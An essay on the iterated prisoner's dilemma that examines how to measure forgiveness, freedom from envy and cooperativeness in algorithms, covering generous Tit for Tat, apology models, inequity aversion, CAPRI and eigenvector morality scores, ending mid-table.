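Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that Tit for Tat's performance deteriorates drastically even when mistakes are arbitrarily rare. Two Tit for Tat players eventually score the same as two players who toss coins. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and if 0.1 per cent do, it comes after about 500.

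Grudger does worse because, after the first mistake, two Grudgers defect for the rest of the game and get about 1 point a round. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) proves that Grudger lacks a "uniformly large basin of attraction", roughly a guaranteed range of starting populations that it would take over, because it behaves like Always Defect after a defection. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares permanent with limited retaliation in a game where players can revise their moves until a deadline and sometimes make mistakes. It concludes that societies whose members are "cooperative, vengeful but also forgiving" usually have higher welfare.

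Noise also harms cooperation between people. In experiments reported in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that people cooperated less when errors occurred and their partner followed strict Tit for Tat. The researchers recommend generosity as the remedy. In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, Klapwijk and Van Lange argue that generosity helps because it communicates trust, which people need when a partner occasionally does less than intended.

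### How much forgiveness is safe

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) studied a strategy called generous Tit for Tat. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability *q* after the other player defects. A higher *q* ends cycles of retaliation sooner but makes defecting more attractive.

Suppose that the partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. She gets 5 points in the first of these rounds. In the second, generous Tit for Tat cooperates with probability *q*, so she gets 3*q* points on average. She would have got 6 points from the two rounds by cooperating in both. Defecting once therefore brings her no gain if

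5 + 3*q* ≤ 6, or *q* ≤ 1/3.

A partner who always defects gets 5 points when generous Tit for Tat forgives and 1 point when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4*q*. This is no more than 3 if *q* is at most 1/2. The limit of one third is stricter, so it decides how much forgiveness is safe. For other payoffs the limit is the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The benefit of forgiveness can also be calculated. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) gives a player's average score in a very long game as 1 + 4*c*′ − *c* − *cc*′, where *c* is how often the player cooperates and *c*′ how often the partner does. If both use the same strategy, each cooperates in a share *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*) of the rounds, where *p* and *q* are the chances of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection, mistakes included. The second column below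 assumes that 1 per cent of moves are mistakes, and the last two assume none.

| Chance of forgiving a defection | Score against a copy of itself | Score of a partner who defects every other round | Score of a partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Tit for Tat) | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 1 (Always Cooperate) | 2.99 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

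Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of what Tit for Tat loses to noise. Raising the rate to one third adds only 0.06 points, and raising it further adds almost nothing while letting partners profit from defecting. Molander had already shown that some unconditional generosity helps against noise without exposing a player to exploitation.

With these payoffs, retaliating against two in three defections is enough to deter exploitation in a long game. Tit for Tat retaliates against every defection, so it would break a rule that allowed only as much retaliation as deterrence requires.

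However, a technical standard could not set a single figure for this limit, because it depends on the weight of future rounds and on the payoffs. If each round has weight *w* relative to the one before, the limit is 1 − 2/(3*w*), which is about 0.26 when *w* is 0.9. It reaches zero when *w* is 2/3, and below that weight even Tit for Tat cannot deter a selfish partner. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3, an agent in a long game can safely forgive two defections in three. An examiner who sees an agent forgive half of all defections therefore cannot judge whether it is prudent or reckless without knowing the payoffs.

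Nowak and Sigmund tested whether forgiveness would spread by simulating populations in which every player made mistakes and successful strategies became more common. In most runs, the strategies closest to Always Defect took over. When the population included a strategy close to Tit for Tat, that strategy nearly disappeared at first, then recovered and drove out the defectors. More generous strategies then replaced it. Nowak and Sigmund called Tit for Tat "the pivot, rather than the aim" of the process.

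Grim repeated the simulation with 121 strategies. Tit for Tat had eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation. Strategies that forgave about 10, 20 and 30 per cent of defections then took over in turn, and the process stopped. But the most forgiving strategy had at one point fallen to less than a trillionth of its original share. Grim calculated that a real population would need hundreds of trillions of members for that strategy to survive so long. He also noted that a Tit for Tat player who never made mistakes would have blocked the more generous strategies altogether.

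Grim then placed the players on a grid, where each played only its neighbours and copied the most successful of them. The best strategy there seemed to forgive two defections in three, twice the limit for two isolated players. A likely explanation is that generous players on a grid mostly meet other generous players, while an exploiter soon has nobody to exploit once its neighbours copy it.

Forgiveness also does well in other simulations with noise. *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996) reports the sociologist Peter Kollock's finding that a generous strategy did better than "an eye for an eye" when players could misread each other's moves. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied a game in which players take turns to move. They found that forgiving may leave a player worse off at first but can leave them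 better off in the long run.

### Apology

A player using Generous Tit for Tat forgives at random because it cannot tell a mistake from an attempt at exploitation. A player who defects by mistake could help the other tell the difference by apologising. Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016) report a series of models of such apologies in *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*. They developed the models with a view to software agents that deal with one another on their users' behalf.

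Their players can make agreements. One player gives up a small amount of payoff to propose that both cooperate for the rest of the game, and whoever breaks the agreement owes the other compensation. The payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Players make mistakes with a fixed probability. Each strategy specifies whether the player proposes or accepts agreements, how the player acts while an agreement holds, and what the player does after somebody breaks it. Successful strategies spread through the population.

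When there were no apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, cooperated as long as the agreements held, and defected for the rest of the game after a violation. Lenaerts and colleagues call this revenge. It did better than switching to Tit for Tat after a violation, at every level of noise they tried. The threat of revenge sustained cooperation, but the researchers did not recommend it for software. They thought users would not expect such harshness from programs acting for them, and would constantly have to step in to settle their programs' disputes.

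The researchers then let players apologise at a cost and let the injured player forgive and keep the agreement. In simulations where 10 per cent of moves went wrong, the outcome changed when an apology cost about 1 point, the same as cooperating. Below that threshold, players who repeatedly made agreements, defected and apologised took over the population, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone. Above it, players who apologised for their mistakes did best, and there was more cooperation than with revenge. When apologies cost too much, revenge again sustained cooperation better.

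The payoffs explain the lower threshold. Defecting on a cooperator earns 2 points instead of 1, so an offender who gives up less than 1 point to apologise still gains from defecting. Having to give up more than 1 point makes the defection a net loss, which discourages it without retaliation, so neither player has to defect again.

Lenaerts and colleagues call an apology sincere if it costs enough. This is a narrow sense of the word, because a company that pays a large settlement and regrets only getting caught would also count as sincere. The cost may still be some evidence of regret if people who don't regret what they did are less willing to pay. But the evidence gets weaker as the offender gets richer, and it is unclear what the cost would show when a program spends somebody else's money.

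The results support designing agents to forgive after an apology only if offending and apologising repeatedly would not benefit the offender. An examiner could test this by offering an agent a series of apologies that require little of the offender and checking when it stops accepting them.

### Formulas for retaliation and forgiveness

To score an agent, researchers have to decide which moves count as forgiveness. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, count a defection as forgiven if the player cooperates in the very next round, and count it as retaliation if the player defects then. Their measure of forgiveness is

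forgiveness = forgiven defections / opponent's defections.

If retaliation is also a share of the opponent's defections, the two scores always add up to 1, because the player must either cooperate or defect in the next round. No agent could then score high on both. Tit for Tat gets 0 for forgiveness and 1 for retaliation, exactly like Grudger, although Axelrod considered only Tit for Tat forgiving. (The checklist in the 2017 proposal would fail Tit for Tat for the same reason.)

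Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, use different formulas:

forgiving = forgiven defections / (opponent's defections + penalties)

retaliatory = reactions / provocations

A penalty occurs when the opponent defects and then seeks forgiveness by cooperating, but the player keeps defecting. A provocation is an "uncalled" defection by the opponent, one that follows a cooperation or opens the game. A reaction is the player's defection immediately after a provocation.

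The formulas don't define when a defection counts as forgiven. Fontana and colleagues describe forgiveness as a tendency to cooperate again after an opponent's defection. That could mean cooperating in the next round or waiting until the opponent has cooperated again. The choice makes a large difference to the scores. If an opponent defects in the second of six rounds and cooperates in the others, the strategies score as follows.

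| | Tit for Tat | Grudger | Always Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | C C D C C C | C C D D D D | C C C C C C |
| Singh and colleagues: forgiveness | 0/1 = 0 | 0/1 = 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Singh and colleagues: retaliation, as a share of the same defections | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 0/1 = 0 |
| Fontana and colleagues: forgiving, if only the next round counts | 0/(1 + 0) = 0 | 0/(1 + 3) = 0 | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 |
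| Fontana and colleagues: forgiving, if a later return to cooperation counts | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 | 0/(1 + 3) = 0 | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 |
| Fontana and colleagues: retaliatory | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 0/1 = 0 |

Fontana and colleagues call Tit for Tat nice, forgiving and retaliatory, which is consistent only with the second reading. They report that none of the language models they tested had all three properties. On the first reading, Tit for Tat would not have had all three in this game either.

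The second reading is also flawed, because it would give two Tit for Tat players a score of 1 for forgiving even if they feuded forever. Each goes back to cooperating one round after the other does, but by then the other has begun to retaliate again. The measure of retaliation would show little of the feud either, because only the first defection was uncalled for.

On the first reading, an agent can score high on both retaliation and forgiveness as Fontana and colleagues measure them. To do so, it would have to defect often without provocation, accept its partner's retaliation without defecting back, and retaliate against the partner's few unprovoked defections. Most of the defections it forgave would then be punishment for its own. Fontana and colleagues' separate measure of unprovoked defections, troublemaking, would identify such an agent, so readers should not rely on the forgiveness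 score alone.

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) counts cooperation with an opponent who always defects as "exploitability" rather than forgiveness, and measures retaliation in games against an opponent who defects at random. Because the opponents differ, the two scores no longer have to add up to 1. This approach also takes into account the difference between cooperating after one defection and cooperating after a hundred in a row.

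Much of the confusion would disappear if researchers used separate words for two kinds of behaviour, as the economists Drew Fudenberg and Anna Dreber and the psychologist David Rand did in a 2012 study of games with mistakes. They used "leniency" for not retaliating at once and "forgiveness" for going back to cooperating after retaliating. An agent has to give up prompt retaliation to be lenient, but it can retaliate every time and still be forgiving in their sense.

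An examiner could measure forgiveness by finding occasions when the partner defects without provocation, the agent retaliates and the partner then cooperates, and counting how often the agent cooperates next. Tit for Tat always does and Grudger never does. Generous Tit for Tat would score 1/3 for leniency, 2/3 for retaliation and 1 for forgiveness. Always Cooperate would get no score for forgiveness, which seems right because it never retaliates. The examiner should also record how long the two players take to return to mutual cooperation, since only this would reveal a feud. That time depends on both players, so a slow recovery may be the partner's fault.

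### Whether resumed cooperation is forgiveness

Philosophers usually mean something else by forgiveness. Their discussion owes much to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop who preached that people should limit their resentment of injuries. Many later writers hold that a person who forgives gives up her resentment for a moral reason. Pamela Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, argued that she must do this while still believing that the act was wrong, that the wrongdoer is responsible for it and that she deserved better.

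By this standard, nobody can forgive an accident, because there is no wrong to resent. A passenger who stumbles on a bus and steps on someone's foot needs only an excuse. The advantage of generous Tit for Tat comes from how it responds to mistakes, so the calculations about noise support giving people the benefit of the doubt, which is good advice but a different virtue from forgiveness.

Tit for Tat doesn't distinguish wrongs from deserved retaliation, because it reacts in the same way to an unprovoked defection and to one that its own mistake provoked. Contrite Tit for Tat comes closer to making this distinction. It keeps track of who is in good standing and doesn't retaliate against a defection that it has deserved. Neither strategy has any resentment to give up, as far as anyone can tell from their few lines of code. Once its partner has cooperated again, Tit for Tat no longer uses any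 information about the earlier defection, which is more like forgetting than forgiving.

In people, too, forgiveness and renewed cooperation can each occur without the other. A woman may forgive a brother who stole from her and still refuse to lend him money. Two companies may resume trade after a bitter dispute because neither can find another partner, while their directors still hate each other. The pricing algorithms that punished a price cut and then returned to high prices did so because this pattern had proved profitable.

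Some researchers would object that this asks too much of a machine. Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, survey models of revenge, apology, forgiveness and guilt that contain no emotions as people know them. They defend these models by appealing to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in producing behaviour, whatever it is made of. If the theory is right, a program could forgive without a brain or a body.

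Resentment affects more of a person's behaviour than a single move can show. A resentful person avoids the offender, warns others about him, remembers the injury for years and may accept a loss to see him fail. Under functionalism, a program would need states with comparable effects before it could resent anyone, and would have to lose some of them when it forgave. Cooperating again after a defection is only one effect of forgiveness, and many other states can produce it.

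A rule that changes a judgement of a person comes somewhat closer to forgiveness than a rule for the next move. In an interview with the Templeton Foundation, one researcher describes the rule "look twice, forgive once". Someone who sees another person defect waits a moment, looks again, and thinks well of him if he is now cooperating. This could be forgiveness, but it could also be the correction of a hasty opinion.

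Resumed cooperation is some evidence of forgiveness in people, because those who still bear a grudge are probably less likely to cooperate. The evidence is stronger when the injured person gains nothing by cooperating, or when she could have hurt the offender without consequences and chose not to.

One could design a similar test for algorithms. After a partner has cheated an agent and then made amends, the examiner lets the agent divide some money between that partner and a stranger. A third party also asks the agent whether the partner has ever cheated it. An agent that answers truthfully and still gives the partner as much as the stranger has kept the information about the wrong but no longer uses it against the partner. This would not prove that the agent had ever felt resentment, but it would at least exclude Tit for Tat, which could not answer the third party's question.

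## Freedom from envy

The last of the four criteria in the 2017 proposal requires an algorithm to be non-envious, which Wang and colleagues define as "not striving to score more than the opponent". Fairness researchers also use "envy" in other ways, and the differences matter because a dislike of being worse off than someone else can protect people from exploitation.

### An aim, an outcome and a preference

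Axelrod's warning against envy concerns a player's aims, but economists and philosophers also apply the word to how people divide goods. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. The economist Duncan Foley proposed this test in the 1960s, and Hal Varian developed it in the 1970s. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin used it in a story about shipwrecked people who share out an island's resources by auction. He held that the division is not equal if any of them would prefer someone else's bundle. The test depends only on which share each person would choose, not on whether anyone feels envious.

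Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal results. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, used it to explain why people often insist on fair shares when they bargain in pairs but behave selfishly in competitive markets. For a person who receives *x* while one other person receives *y*, their formula is

utility = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

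The weight *α* measures how much the person minds being behind, and *β* measures how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that *β* is at least 0 and less than 1. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, receiving 4 while the other person receives 6 is worth 2 to her, and receiving 6 while the other person receives 4 is worth 5.

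Suppose that two nurses, Ada and Ben, have to cover a night shift and a day shift between them.

| Arrangement | Is anyone trying to get more than the other? | Does anyone prefer the other's share? | Is the pay unequal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights pay £300 and days £200. Ada takes nights because she needs the money, and Ben would rather sleep at home | No | No | Yes |
| The same, except that Ada takes nights in order to earn more than Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
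| Both shifts pay £250 and both nurses want days. Ben wins the toss of a coin | No | Yes | No |

Only the second arrangement goes against Axelrod's advice, and only the third fails the envy test. Someone who dislikes unequal pay would object to the first two.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shares are just points. Anyone who wants more points prefers the larger share, so a result is envy-free only if the scores are equal. Mutual defection is therefore envy-free, at 1 point each. Varian called a division fair only if it is also efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Mutual cooperation is both envy-free and efficient. Always Cooperate has no envy in Axelrod's sense, but it can easily get a result that is not envy-free, as it does against Always Defect.

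### Resentment as a defence against extortion

A partner who cooperates in every round with the extortionate algorithm gets 1.91 points a round to its 3.73. On Axelrod's advice she should accept this, because no other strategy would earn her more against that algorithm. A partner who dislikes being behind may see it differently. For every *g* points she gains over mutual defection, the algorithm gains 3*g*, so her utility is

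1 + *g* − *α*(3*g* − *g*) = 1 + *g*(1 − 2*α*).

If *α* is less than one half, her utility rises with *g*, and she does best to cooperate all the time. If *α* is more than one half, every gain makes her feel worse off, and she prefers mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point. With *α* at 0.6, for example, full cooperation is worth 0.82 to her. More generally, if an extortioner takes *m* points for each point it allows its partner, she prefers mutual defection when *α* exceeds 1/(*m* − 1).

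Fehr and Schmidt used experiments with the ultimatum game to estimate how *α* varies between people. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder with weight *α* rejects any share below *α*/(1 + 2*α*). Playing against the extortionate algorithm is similar, since the partner can have a quarter of whatever the two gain over mutual defection. The first three columns below give Fehr and Schmidt's estimates. The last two follow from the formula, assuming the partner cooperates in every round.

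| Weight on being behind, *α* | Share of people | Smallest share they accept | Largest multiple they accept | Scores at that multiple: partner, extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any | No limit | Close to 1, close to 4.33 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 3 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 2 | 2.25, 3.50 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 1.25 | 2.74, 3.17 |

The more a partner dislikes being behind, the closer to equal the scores must be for her to cooperate with an extortioner. An agent without this dislike would cooperate even if the extortioner gained a hundred points over mutual defection for each point the agent gained. The agent would then get 1.03 points a round and the extortioner 4.31.

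On these estimates, 40 per cent of people would refuse to cooperate with the extortionate algorithm, which is close to the third of students who had stopped cooperating with extortionate programs by the end of the 2014 experiment. However, many of the other students cooperated some of the time, whereas this simple formula predicts that people cooperate always or never. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, explain the students' behaviour as a trade-off. A person playing against an extortioner has to choose between a high score and an equal one, whereas full cooperation with a generous program brings both.

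A selfish agent might also refuse to cooperate at first, hoping for better terms. But the extortionate algorithm never changes its terms, so a selfish agent would give in once it learned this, while an agent that resents being behind would keep refusing.

The resentful partner is still not envious in Axelrod's sense, because she cannot outscore the extortionate algorithm and is at most trying to draw level. Axelrod's students, who defected to get ahead of each other, enjoyed being ahead, which in the formula would make *β* negative. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist, but left them out because they hardly affect the outcome of the games in the article. A standard for algorithms could forbid a negative *β* and still permit a positive *α*. If it forbade both, it would require algorithms to accept extortion on any terms.

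A person whose *α* is 4 resents having less so strongly that they would give up a dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by $1.25, even if the richer person had just been lucky. The formula includes only results, and Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that they left out intentions to keep it simple. *Why social preferences matter* treats inequity aversion as separate from reciprocity, which means responding to friendly or hostile acts without expecting to gain. An ethical agent arguably needs something closer to reciprocity, so that it resists exploitation without resenting other people's good fortune.

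Resentment also protects fairness only where the resentful person can change the result. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an ultimatum game with several responders, in which the share goes to one of those who accept the offer, chosen at random. By the fifth round the average offer had fallen to 15 per cent, and 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept nothing. Refusing achieves little in this game because somebody else will accept. Similarly, a company whose software extorts its customers would lose little when one leaves if another is waiting to replace her.

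In other groups, a few resentful people can make everyone behave better. Fehr and Schmidt collected experiments in which each member of a group could pay into a common fund that benefited them all. In the final round, 73 per cent paid nothing. In another experiment, members could also spend money to reduce one another's earnings, and roughly 80 per cent paid in everything they had. Most of the punishment came from people who had contributed and fell on those who had not. Fehr and Schmidt show that, in theory, one person can keep a group of selfish people contributing if she dislikes earning less than others enough to punish them, and dislikes earning more than others enough to contribute herself. Without the chance to punish, the same resentment makes cooperation harder, because people who hate being exploited stop contributing when others do.

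### Whether striving can be seen

A player can win without trying to beat anyone. Against a partner who always cooperates, a greedy player and an envious player would both defect in every round, winning each by 5 points to 0. The greedy player wants the 5 points and would not mind if the partner also got 5, while the envious player wants to score more than the partner.

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma cannot separate these two motives, because defecting always improves both a player's score and her position relative to the other player. An examiner could instead let the agent choose either 4 points for each player or 3 for itself and 1 for the other. A greedy agent would choose the first option. An agent that chose the second would give up a point to get ahead, which in Fehr and Schmidt's formula means that *β* is below −1/2. The repeated game offers a similar choice if the agent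 knows that its partner is Grudger, since steady cooperation then earns the most points in a long game, while an early defection secures a lead. An agent that does not know this might defect only to find out how its partner responds.

Another difficulty is that points may not measure what the agent cares about. The mathematician Ethan Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that the payoffs in the game's definition are units of utility, so they should already include everything that matters to the player. Fehr and Schmidt estimated that *β* is about 0.6 for 40 per cent of people. For such a person, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. She is not tempted to defect on a cooperator, so she is not playing a prisoner's dilemma, and an examiner who sees her cooperate might wrongly credit her with resisting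 temptation.

### Partner strategies and rival strategies

Game theorists can avoid the question of aims by classifying strategies according to the scores they guarantee. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) defines several such classes, and in each the guarantee must hold whatever the other player does.

- A partner strategy is nice, and if its own average score is below 3, so is the other player's.
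- A rival strategy never scores less than the other player on average. (The 2015 article calls it "competitive".)
- A submissive strategy never scores more than the other player on average.

In a very long game without mistakes, where the opening moves don't affect the averages, the familiar strategies fall into these classes as follows.

| | Partner strategy | Rival strategy | Submissive strategy |
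|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grudger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generous algorithm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extortionate algorithm | No | Yes | No |
| Always Defect | No | Yes | No |
| Always Cooperate | No | No | Yes |

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund proved that two opponents are enough to determine whether a memory-one strategy belongs to one of these classes. To find out whether an algorithm is a rival, an examiner can play it against Always Defect and against the strategy (0, 0, 0, 1), which opens with a defection and cooperates only after mutual defection. If the algorithm's average payoff is at least as high as its opponent's in both games, no opponent can outscore it. The examiner has to know that the algorithm considers only the previous round, and has to run enough rounds to estimate the averages well.

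An examiner who knows a memory-one strategy's four probabilities can check whether it is a rival without playing against it. In a very long game, the strategy is a rival if it never cooperates after DD and its probabilities of cooperating after CD and DC add up to no more than 1. The extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) meets both conditions, since 1/2 and 7/26 add up to about 0.77, but it would still earn a mark for non-envy on the 2017 checklist.

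But the rival class also includes Tit for Tat, which never gets ahead, so a standard that failed every rival strategy would treat self-protection as envy. The submissive class comes closer to what Axelrod seems to have had in mind, because its members cannot outscore anyone in the long run. Yet it includes Always Cooperate and might exclude a player without envy. Someone who defects only to protect herself could finish ahead if the other player makes a mistake.

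Partner strategies capture a different part of Axelrod's advice. A player using one offers the other an equal share of the best joint result and ensures that the other cannot do better any other way. The definition doesn't limit how far the player can get ahead of the other. Grudger qualifies, even though it keeps exploiting an opponent who defected only once, by mistake.

Most real interactions eventually end, and Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak point out that no strategy can be both a partner and a rival if the expected number of rounds is finite. A partner strategy must never be the first to defect, because otherwise two players using it could not collect the full reward. A rival strategy must never be the first to cooperate, because the other player might defect in that round and keep the lead. Tit for Tat is therefore no longer a rival strategy, and players who all use rival strategies defect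 in every round.

People's position can also affect whether they act as rivals. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak describe an experiment in which one player, chosen at random, could replace a co-player every ten rounds with somebody who was sitting out and earning nothing. Players with this power learned to make the others cooperate while cooperating much less themselves. An algorithm that treats an examiner as an equal might likewise act as a rival towards customers who depend on it.

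### Friendly rivals

A strategy that was both a partner and a rival would appeal to a company, because it would cooperate with anyone willing to cooperate and never lose out to anyone who was not. Tit for Tat does both in an endless game, but only if nobody makes mistakes. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) searched for strategies that do both when mistakes are rare but possible. Such a strategy has to forgive mistaken defections and punish malicious ones without direct information about which is which.

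They considered strategies that leave nothing to chance. None that look back only one round qualify. Of the 65,536 that look back two rounds, eight do. With three rounds there are about 18 quintillion strategies, and Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to find the roughly 7 trillion that qualify. They picked out one that people can understand and named it CAPRI, after its rules:

1. Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
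2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
3. Punish a defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

If two players use CAPRI and one defects by mistake, the other defects once in the next round while the offender cooperates, and then both cooperate again. Each gets 5 points from the two rounds, so a player who defected on purpose and accepted the punishment would get one point less than from steady cooperation. If the strategy used only two rounds of memory, recovering this way would let an opponent exploit it repeatedly.

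A player can use CAPRI without knowing the payoffs, and Murase and Baek note that the player can also announce it without risk, because an opponent who knows the rules still cannot earn more than the player. Both features would help anyone writing a technical standard. In Murase and Baek's simulated populations, CAPRI displaced most other strategies over a wide range of conditions. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) addresses the same problem for larger groups, where the number of possible strategies soon becomes too large for any computer to search.

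CAPRI is much less attractive to someone who always cooperates. Suppose that a CAPRI player defects on her by mistake. He cooperates in the next round, ready to accept his punishment, but she does not punish him. The first four rules do not cover this case, so he defects, and he keeps defecting for as long as she cooperates. In each of those rounds, he gets 5 points and she gets 0.

Murase and Baek wanted this result. They required a successful strategy to outscore Always Cooperate when mistakes are rare, because unconditional cooperators in an evolving population might otherwise multiply until defectors could prey on them. But an algorithm that exploited its most trusting customers for that reason would be hard to defend. About 2.8 trillion of the friendly rivals do not meet Murase and Baek's requirement. Since a rival never scores less than its opponent, they must score the same as unconditional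 cooperators in the long run. People drafting an ethical standard could choose from these strategies if they accepted the risk that Murase and Baek wanted to avoid. The result also holds only for games that continue indefinitely and in which later rounds count as much as earlier ones.

### Learning agents that dislike inequality

Designers can also give an agent the preference itself and let it learn how to act. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes and colleagues did this with programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. They added terms for being behind and being ahead to each agent's reward, much as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The agents then played games in which selfish behaviour brings immediate reward but hurts the group later. In one of them, food grows only if somebody spends time cleaning up waste.

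Agents that disliked being ahead solved some of these problems without punishing anyone. In groups of five such agents, two consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group did well. This worked only if enough agents had this preference. Even a few agents that disliked being behind could bring about cooperation, because they punished defectors immediately. Aversion to being ahead was particularly effective where agents had to contribute to something that benefited everyone, and aversion to being behind worked better where they had to avoid using up a shared resource.

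Timing seems to explain part of the benefit. A selfish learner has trouble connecting what it does now with a much later loss, whereas a penalty for getting ahead arrives immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. Inequity aversion may therefore have helped these agents partly by helping them learn, whatever its merits as a moral attitude.

The simulations that McAvoy and colleagues published in 2022 provide similar evidence for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where learners that tried to narrow the gap in scores as well as raise the total usually ended up cooperating. An examiner could find the dislike of inequality in agents like those of Hughes and colleagues without watching them play, because the designers wrote weights on being ahead and being behind into the reward. Those weights show what the designers wanted the agents to learn, but not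 whether the agents learned it or only some habit that earned the same reward in training.

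## Scoring an agent from the record of its moves

An examiner who cannot inspect an agent's code or the rewards its designers gave it can still score the agent from the record of its moves. This requires a scoring rule, and different rules can rank the same agents differently.

### Four ways to count cooperation

In *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner’s dilemma players*, Singer-Clark (2014) proposed several such rules while an undergraduate at MIT. He wanted the rules to represent moral views that people actually hold, and did not argue for any one view.

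The simplest score is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which a player cooperated. The good-partner rating is the share of games in which the player cooperated at least as often as its opponent, so two players who always defect against each other both get the highest possible rating.

Neither rule depends on who the partner was, so helping a cheat counts as much as helping anybody else. Two further rules do depend on the partner. In *Archive for June, 2014*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014) says he had the idea behind them at sixteen, after learning how search engines could rank web pages. A page is important if important pages link to it. This definition sounds circular, but a computer can use linear algebra to work out which pages are important. Aaronson thought the same method might work for a circular definition of morality, in which a moral person cooperates with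 moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones.

Everyone starts with the same number of credits. Each player's credits are then recalculated from how much it cooperated with each of the others, with more weight on partners who have more credits. After many repetitions the proportions usually settle. If *a*ᵢⱼ is player *i*'s cooperation with player *j*, the final scores *s* satisfy

*λsᵢ* = *a*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*s*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*s*ₙ

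for every player, with the same number *λ* each time. Mathematicians call such a list of scores an eigenvector, and the rules use the one with the largest *λ*. Aaronson and Singer-Clark named their two versions eigenjesus and eigenmoses. In eigenjesus, cooperation runs from 0 for a player who always defects on a partner to 1 for one who always cooperates. In eigenmoses it runs from −1 to 1, so defecting on a player with a negative score earns credit.

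A program in a tournament runs its code, and both its points and its moral score are people's interpretations of its moves. Aaronson answered the objection that the programs were only trying to score points, and did not know that anyone would grade their morals, by saying that they did not know they were trying to score points either.

### A tournament with four players

The Axelrod library is free software for running tournaments like Axelrod's. Its guide *Calculate Morality Metrics* applies Singer-Clark's rules to four players, each of which plays 200-round games against the others and a copy of itself. The table shows the share of rounds in which the player on the left cooperated with the player at the top.

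| | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat | Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| Grudger | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.005 is one round in 200, the opening move before Tit for Tat and Grudger have seen a defection.

Always Defect never cooperates, so its Eigenjesus score is 0, and the other strategies' scores don't depend on how they treat it. Each of the other three always cooperates with all three, itself included, so their scores are equal. The library scales the scores so that their squares add up to 1, so each of these three scores is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

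For eigenmoses, 1 stays 1, 0 becomes −1, and 0.005 becomes −0.99. Let *a* be the score of Always Cooperate, *d* that of Always Defect, and *t* that of Tit for Tat and of Grudger, whose rows are the same. Then

*λa* = *a* + *d* + 2*t*

*λd* = −(*a* + *d* + 2*t*)

*λt* = *a* − 0.99*d* + 2*t*

The first two equations give *d* = −*a*. Putting this into the others leaves *λa* = 2*t* and *λt* = 1.99*a* + 2*t*, so *λ*² − 2*λ* − 3.98 = 0. The larger solution is *λ* ≈ 3.23, which makes *t* about 1.62 times *a*. After scaling, the scores match the library's.

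| | Cooperation rate | Good-partner rating | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Always Defect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.37 |
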